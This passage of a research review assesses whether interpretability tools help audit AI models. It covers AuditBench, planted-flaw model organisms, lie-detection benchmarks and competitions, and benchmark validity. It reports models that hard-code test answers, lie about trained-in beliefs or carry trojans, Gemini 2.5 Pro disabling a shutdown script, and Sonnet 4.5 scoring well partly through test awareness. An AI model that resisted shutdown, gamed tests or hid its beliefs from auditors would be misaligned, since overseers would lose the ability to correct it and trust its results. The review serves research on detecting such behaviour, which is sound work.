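Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surface relevant evidence when tested separately often fail to improve an agent's investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that agents don't always use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never called the text completion tool.

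Tools can also distract the agent. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The agent can also have good evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. On a model that cheats at coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

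A stronger agent might have understood the hint, so AuditBench's results don't set a limit on what SAEs can contribute. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. But they had already filtered the output of their SAE and activation oracle tools in several rounds, because before filtering it was too long and noisy for the agent to use.

AuditBench's scoring does not penalize false alarms. An agent that names nine imaginary flaws and one real one gets full marks, and all 56 models have a planted flaw, so an agent can't lose marks for suspecting a sound model. The benchmark therefore tests whether an investigator thinks of the right problem. A developer deciding whether to release a model would also need to know which of the ten suspicions was true.

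### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The main objection to these tests is that narrow training makes a flaw stand out. Julian Minder and colleagues have shown that such training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain that an investigator can exploit this with a Taboo model by looking at the point where the reply begins and noting any concept that is active there but appears nowhere in the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent such traces by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data for their Taboo and User Gender models.

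Flaws that arise in ordinary training may leave less conspicuous traces. To test this, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected examples of strange behaviour from models that nobody had tampered with. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that picks a random number between 2 and 11, and wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

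Experiments like this one supply an answer key for natural behaviour. The researchers turned each investigation into claims that a specific edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they dropped the cases in between. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, Claude could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation.

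None of the three tools improved the predictions. Neither switching the predictor to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro nor spending a night on an automated search for better prompts and settings for each tool changed that result. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Adam Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles, so hostility to the tools is unlikely to explain the results.

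This is the best available evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, but the two tests differ in task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. AuditBench's agent has to discover what a model does wrong, while Opus already knew what the model had done and had to predict what would change it. Activations could be useful for suggesting what is wrong with a model but poor for identifying the cause, in which case both results would hold even for flaws of the same kind. The Opus test also excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

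Karvonen, Ong and colleagues concede that nobody needs a tool for questions that can be answered by editing the prompt. They defend the test as a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested. If a tool can't explain an error about random numbers, people have little reason to trust its answers to such questions.

### Damaged organisms

How researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless quirks by several training methods and concluded that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest that this is partly because researchers usually check that a model has acquired the flaw but often neglect the training's other effects.

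Training a model to hide a rule can damage it severely. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 models from Pando, which hide a decision rule such as when to buy a car. The models retained most of the original model's knowledge, but their reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems was easy to distinguish from the original's. One of them, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. This makes the test unfair to black-box methods, because asking for an explanation is the most obvious one to try.

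Damage to a model's general ability seems to make the logit lens, a white-box tool, look worse than it is. When Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same rules with a gentler method, the lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Across 19 of the models with quirks, the lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a test of general knowledge. These are correlations, and the 19 models cover only three quirks and share a base model with only about a billion parameters. But together with the traces that Minder and colleagues found, these results mean that an unrealistic model organism can bias a comparison in either direction.

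The gentler method is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses instead of on responses to imitate. Wang, Bau and Wallace also recommend blending the flawed model with the original:

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁

Here W₀ holds the original weights, W₁ the weights after training, and q is a number between 0 and 1. A researcher can lower q until the model otherwise behaves normally, as long as the flaw remains. In tests on new models with biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, this method preserved general abilities better than training alone.

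Better training only partly answers the objection, because even a realistic model with a planted bias learned it from examples written for that purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues reply more modestly that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates a future model's flaws, so a tool should have to work on several kinds. No white-box tool has done so on AuditBench.

### How to tell that a model lied

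Lie detection adds a further difficulty, because a researcher must first show that the model lied. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player who bluffs with a stick insect. Both mislead, but only the player acts because of what someone else will believe. In another of their examples, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice has probably learned a reflex, and a detector that catches it might miss a model that schemes. A model that says something false because a prompt told it to play a liar may just be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

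Experiments can help distinguish strategic deception from a reflex. Changing the model's beliefs about what the listener knows should change its answers if the deception is strategic, whereas a reflex should continue regardless. But each kind of lie needs a separate investigation.

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, avoids the question of intent by counting a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. For instance, a model that sees its tests fail and then writes "I fixed the code, it runs now" has lied. The benchmark measures belief by whether the model answers consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, which rules out most ordinary mistakes. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. According to Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, these vary in what the lies are about (the world or the model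 itself) and what leads to them (the prompt or earlier training).

Lies that a model learned in earlier training are the most relevant to safety and the hardest to verify. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without any belief about the sky. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, Cywiński and colleagues' model, which supposedly believed its user was female, treated the user as male in 23% of new situations.

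Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. The models state the hidden belief in their reasoning and contradict it in their answer. When a user asked one of them to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form because it took the user to be a woman. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers then tested four detectors on these models and on lies induced by prompts. The scores are median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

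| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model reads the reasoning and the answer | – | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

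Only part of the fall seems to come from the lies being trained in. As a control, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender in the same way. The last two detectors in the table did badly there too, so they probably failed because of the kind of lie, not because it was trained in. Only the Did-You-Lie probe, which scored 0.85 on the prompted version, seems to have failed because of the training. Part of the Apollo probe's loss also comes from a badly placed threshold. Its AUROC on trained-in lies was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Cooney and colleagues also found a threshold error in the probe's original evaluation, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73%.

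The judge's success is partly circular because the researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. They acknowledge that this circularity is a general problem, and Schmidt Sciences' definition of deception had it too. Every benchmark of this kind will leave out the lies that no existing method can detect, which are the ones an interpretability tool would be most valuable for detecting.

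Cooney and colleagues reply by separating two uses of a detector. It could support a confident statement that a model does not hold some dangerous belief, which they consider well out of reach. It could also be one of several tools that help an auditor decide where to look. Moderate accuracy is enough for this second use, and the detector does not have to distinguish lies from other misbehaviour.

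Two experiments on Anthropic's alignment blog give baselines for white-box detectors. In one, asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, including on lies from fine-tuning. Training the model to be honest before asking raised this to 0.88, while probes and steering did worse than these simpler methods. In the other, fine-tuning a model to spot its own lies raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but only to about 0.70–0.75 on new ones.

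### The lie detection competition

This failure on new kinds of lie is why the competition that Schmidt Sciences supported is blinded. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) explains that nine independent teams built the datasets and that the organisers rank detectors by average AUROC on hidden test sets. The competition has separate black-box and white-box tracks, which should show how much detectors gain from access to a model's internals.

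Nineteen teams submitted detectors in the summer of 2026. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* gives scores on the two validation sets, but the results on the hidden tests are still to come. EleutherAI led for most of the month, and its best black-box detector had an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.945 for its white-box detector. A team from Groningen overtook it on the last day with about 0.95 and 0.97. White-box access raised the average AUROC by about 0.02 for both teams. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, since teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and see its score.

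EleutherAI's detector uses a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge answers the user's question itself without seeing the suspect model's reply, breaks that reply into claims, and then decides whether it is honest. The white-box version also asks the suspect whether its own answer was honest, and reads the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". It uses a probe on activations only when the conversation involves tools and the judge finds no claim to check. So most of the gain of 0.02 probably came from questioning the suspect, and very little from interpretability in the usual sense. EleutherAI had done so well with black-box methods that it saw no point in developing a separate white-box one, so the gap doesn't show how much a determined white-box effort could achieve.

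The black-box scores also need caution. Most of the example lies are false statements of fact, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. EleutherAI told its judge to call a reply deceptive if any claim in it was confidently stated but false, which would also cover honest mistakes. The method catches lies when the suspect knows the truth, but it can't establish on its own whether the suspect does.

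A judge can partly make up for this by guessing what the suspect knows. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, a polite claim not to know the answer. The reply contained no clue, but three judges still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, which can work because models learn from much the same text. Such guessing wouldn't help with a secret that only the suspect knows, such as an objective it acquired in training.

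White-box access should be most useful for such secrets, but the probes were unreliable. EleutherAI later tested five probes on a wider set of lies. Each did very well on some datasets but fell significantly below chance on at least one, giving honest answers higher deception scores than lies. An auditor who trusted such a probe on a new kind of lie could be worse off than with no probe.

### In developers' own audits

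Developers already use interpretability to audit models they plan to release, where there are no known answers to check the results against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues point to the system cards (safety reports published with new models) for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether a model was thinking about its grader, or had noticed it was being tested without saying so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

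The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is the best candidate for a case in which a tool changed a conclusion, because steering showed that the model's perfect test results partly reflected its awareness of being tested. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have made a different decision about the model without the tool. AuditBench also gives a reason for caution, because if steering a model towards honesty can make it confess to faults it doesn't have, steering might also produce some misbehaviour that the model would never show by itself.

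There are few public cases in which an interpretability tool helped a developer explain a known fault. Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe some in their paper on natural-language autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined the paper's four case studies and found that Opus could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the tool, because whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and could have unintentionally included a hint. A developer would also still have to find out which guess was right, though for the Russian reply she could search the training data.

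## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness for safety?

A developer who wants an SAE to help audit a model could look at SAEBench and pick the one with the best scores. This would be a sound choice only if the following claims were all true:

1. The benchmark measures what its makers say it measures, such as the accuracy of an SAE's labels (construct validity).
2. Methods with more of this property do better on safety tasks, such as finding a hidden objective, so the scores forecast performance there (predictive validity).
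3. The scores still forecast performance after researchers start designing methods to raise them.

A benchmark can have construct validity without predictive validity. Reconstruction error is a valid measure of reconstruction, but it is unclear whether lowering it helps anyone. A score could also predict audit results without measuring the right property, for example if it mostly reflected how much computing power a method's developers could afford. SAEBench's label test has a problem with construct validity, because SAEs trained on random networks can score about as well on such tests as SAEs trained on real networks.

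Schmidt Sciences asks for evidence of both kinds of validity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a result that illustrates why predictive validity needs a separate check. To test whether a model can explain its own answers, some researchers plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model's explanation accounts for it. Hase and Potts found that a method that gained 35 percentage points on this test gained only 2 on a more general set of questions.

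### Ranking the same methods twice

To test whether a benchmark forecasts usefulness, a researcher could score the same methods on the benchmark and on an audit, rank them on each, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

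Suppose five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the benchmark and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 on the audit. Four methods differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. With only five methods, this correlation is not significant at the 5% level on a one-sided or a two-sided test. Of the 120 possible audit rankings, eight agree with the benchmark at least this well, so an irrelevant benchmark would do as well by chance 6.7% of the time, or 13.3% if equally strong disagreement also counts. To be significant on the two-sided test, the correlation would have to reach about 0.65 with ten methods and about 0.45 with twenty.

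Noise makes a real link between benchmark scores and audit results harder to detect. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between methods. The expected observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the benchmark's reliability were 0.5 and the audit's were 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.5. Several SAEBench metrics are noisy enough for this to matter. The metrics also often give different rankings of similar SAEs, so they can't all closely predict the results of the same audit.

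Even if benchmark rankings correlated perfectly with rankings by usefulness, the top method on both might still do worse than prompting, because rankings don't show whether any method is worth using. The property that the benchmark measures also might not cause a method's success. If larger SAEs had both better labels and better audit results, improving a small SAE's labels might not improve its audit results.

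A literature search found no study that ranks the same interpretability methods on a benchmark and on an audit and correlates the ranks. Such a study is difficult partly because benchmarks and audits have few methods in common. SAEBench compares SAEs with one another, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used SAEs from a single source, the company Goodfire, in AuditBench. Their results therefore can't show whether an SAE with better SAEBench scores makes a better auditing tool. DAS did best at locating variables in MIB, but it can't help an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

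Sheshadri and colleagues ran into the problem while building AuditBench. Running a full audit after every small change to a tool would have taken too long, so they used a quicker test of whether the tool's output was informative about the planted flaw. The tool-to-agent gap appeared even though this test used some of the same models and flaws as the audit, which made it a much closer match than any SAEBench metric.

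The missing study looks feasible. A researcher could train 20 SAEs of different designs on one model, score them on SAEBench, and give each one to the same agent for the same set of audits. At AuditBench's scale of 56 target models and 16 runs per model, this would take 17,920 runs. Even a smaller study should include models with flaws planted in several ways, because the training method strongly affects which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace took a useful precaution when they correlated the properties of their model organisms with audit results. They subtracted the average for each type of flaw, so that flaws that are easy to find with any tool would not create a correlation.

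### The closest existing study

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with steering instead of an audit. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's labels with SAEBench's automated interpretability metric and its steering with AxBench's method. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

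The result was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is an insufficient proxy for steering performance.

Even 0.30 may overstate what the label score adds. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and the confidence interval included zero. Part of the link may therefore come from sparsity, which a researcher can set directly without consulting a benchmark. The two scores also seem to depend on the same labels, which alone should create some correlation between them. If a latent's label is wrong, a language model using that label will make bad predictions about where the latent is active, and steering with the latent will probably fail to produce the concept that the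 label names.

The correlation also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active latents and −0.22 for those with about 520, though the second value could easily be due to chance. These figures are rough because there were only 15 SAEs at each level, but they suggest that a benchmark may predict usefulness for one kind of SAE and not for another.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the output score that Arad and colleagues had proposed, and the correlation with label quality fell to about zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that readable labels are irrelevant for the latents that steer best. However, in their outline of the method, the second comparison is between label quality and the *gain* from choosing better latents. An SAE that already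 steered well might have little to gain, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against label quality than it looks.

The study covers one of SAEBench's eight metrics, and steering a model to talk about cake is not a safety task. It does show that researchers can run the test at a reasonable scale, and that the usual assumption about readable latents does poorly when tested. The other direct check on SAEs is Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of eight SAE designs, in which better reconstruction did not clearly lead to better probes.

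*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also found no helpful link when it studied people using Shapley explanations, which divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. After allowing for the difficulty of each case and the experience of each analyst, it found that better scores on standard metrics were not associated with clearer explanations or more confident analysts. Sparser explanations were associated with less confidence. Shapley explanations don't show what happens inside a network, and lower confidence could be a good thing when the model is wrong. Still, the result on sparsity undercuts the common assumption that people find short explanations easier to use.

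### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Absorption in SAEs shows how this happens. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a latent for each direction would activate both on "short", each at a strength of 1. The number of active latents, L0, would be 2. The sum of their strengths, which training penalises, would also be 2.

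Now suppose that training turns the "short" latent so that it points halfway between the two directions. At a strength of √2 (about 1.41), this latent alone produces the same reconstruction. L0 falls to 1 and the penalty falls by 29%, so the SAE scores better on sparsity and the same on reconstruction. But the latent for "starts with S" no longer activates on a word that starts with S, because the SAE has merged concepts that the researcher wanted to keep apart.

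Researchers can make the same mistake when they choose between designs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team admit to "significant tactical errors" in the team's SAE research. They think they would have progressed much faster if they had measured themselves on tasks such as probing, where SAEs could clearly fail, instead of on reconstruction and sparsity.

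Practical tasks can go wrong in the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every more carefully planned lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports their approach, calls this the approach's main risk. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly asking how a method could do well on a task without serving the real goal, and testing on different data.

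Researchers could also test for this effect directly by comparing SAEs designed before SAEBench existed with those designed afterwards. If SAEBench scores predict audit results only for the earlier SAEs, optimising for the benchmark has probably weakened the link between scores and audit results.

### Judging methods by what they let people do

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, argued in 2023 that an interpretation of a network is good to the extent that it is useful to an engineer. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an image classifier that seems to respond to dogs. Casper would be impressed if removing the neuron stopped the network from recognising dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of picture, and left its other abilities intact. Showing only that the neuron is more active on pictures of dogs would not satisfy him.

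Casper wanted benchmarks to test whether a method helps someone predict how a network will behave on unusual inputs, edit the network in a controlled way, or replace it with something simpler. To see how far the field was from this, he looked at the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. He judged that none of them connected its method to anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, but he selected it by title, so he could not hand-pick bad papers.

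Filan (2023) interviewed Casper about these arguments and about a benchmark he had helped build. Casper and his collaborators planted trojans in neural networks, which are flaws that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then measured whether nine interpretability methods helped people identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people succeeded less than half the time on average. Casper preferred trojans to ordinary errors because the trigger may not occur in any existing dataset, so testing the network on more data won't reveal it. A dangerous flaw in a future model might be hard to find for the same reason.

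Nanda and colleagues reach a similar view but are more willing to use substitutes. They start from a "North Star", a real goal such as detecting a model that schemes against its developers, and look for a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because they can't name a goal it would bring closer.

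A proxy task can still test understanding. Nanda and colleagues praise the game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective, but they note that the teams had access to a training dataset with some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, and it is unclear whether this would work on a model whose bad objective arose by accident.

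They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to look at its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

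Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also want to judge research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability. They argue that the field needs the right evaluation criteria more than new methods.

### The case for understanding first

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* responds to the same lack of practical impact but recommends almost the opposite order of work. It argues that researchers should first define what an explanation is and which properties it needs, then design evaluations, and only then turn to applications. This objection is reasonable, since the field still uses "faithfulness" in two senses. But it assumes that people can choose the right properties before they have seen which ones help, and the SAE research of 2024 gives reason to doubt that.

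Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing for himself, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, because each experiment gives only a little information and may suggest a misleading picture. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety technique works won't know when it is about to stop working.

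Gao thinks understanding can be scored. He wants to test explanations of features by replacing a model's real activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. For circuits, he favours strict tests that alter everything the explanation treats as unimportant. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests he can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard.

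As evidence of progress, Gao says his team can now explain behaviours about as complex as the Mary task with roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The published Mary circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. However, Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained an existing model. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that his team could extend the approach to existing models.

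According to one reply to Gao, full understanding may not be attainable. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. A person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model to answer even one question about it with certainty. If Gao would accept answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, his position is close to the pragmatic one, according to the same reply.

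In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter named Richard makes a more radical case for basic research. He argues that nobody can identify the uses of the most important discoveries in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. On this view, the best interpretability research might fail every practical benchmark for years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true of some breakthroughs and think part of the field should work this way, but they believe too many researchers already do because it is more enjoyable.

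### Can anyone name the right intermediate goals?

Nanda and Gao disagree less than their labels, "pragmatic" and "ambitious", suggest. Both want regular feedback, and both expect to replace their measures when they find flaws. Nanda and colleagues would choose measures visibly connected to a safety problem, while Gao would measure how complete and accurate an explanation is and trust that uses will follow. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* rejects the pragmatic approach as "quietly broken". *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) credits it with grounding research in how models actually behave, but argues that both sides miss something.

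Richard's historical examples are weak evidence that goals can't be chosen in advance, because people remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5, provides better evidence. The team tends to follow its curiosity until it understands a behaviour. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. So a practical task may be a good final test even if it is a poor guide to what to try next. Nanda and colleagues largely allow for this by suggesting that researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that the findings help with.

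Gao's measures have the same gap as SAEBench's. Nobody has shown that a circuit that passes a stricter faithfulness test is more useful to an auditor than one that passes a weaker test. Gao could reply that the benefit will appear only when explanations are nearly complete, and that half an explanation may be worth much less than half as much as a complete one. That is possible, but it would mean that rising scores are little evidence of usefulness until explanations are nearly complete.

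### Does losing to a prompt today matter?

White-box methods have mostly performed worse than prompting and other simple techniques on current models. Nanda and colleagues consider these results informative because they expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, at least if those systems arrive soon. The results matter less if future systems are very different, as Gao expects. They also matter less if a capable model learns to hide its reasoning, because simply reading that reasoning would lose its advantage.

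Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to this second view, since intervening on the model's activations revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But the intervention used a simple steering direction. Nanda and colleagues would once have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but they say SAEs did not beat the simple direction.

AuditBench provides some evidence against the idea that white-box tools become more valuable as models get better at concealment. The tools should have helped most on the models with the strongest training against confessing, but on average they made the agent's results slightly worse. This doesn't refute the idea, since training a model to deny a planted quirk only crudely imitates a model that conceals something for its own reasons. *Pando* also points out that such audits don't limit the number of questions an investigator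 can ask, so she can often get the secret out of the model directly. These audits therefore reveal little about what a white-box tool would add when questioning fails.

Both sides could learn more from repeating the same comparison on successive models than from any single result. If white-box methods will be more useful on future models, adding them to the best black-box tools should help more as models get better at concealment, even if it doesn't help at first. A method that performs worse today but closes the gap with each generation of models would deserve continued funding. If the gap stayed the same or widened, it would be much harder to justify the method by appealing to future models.
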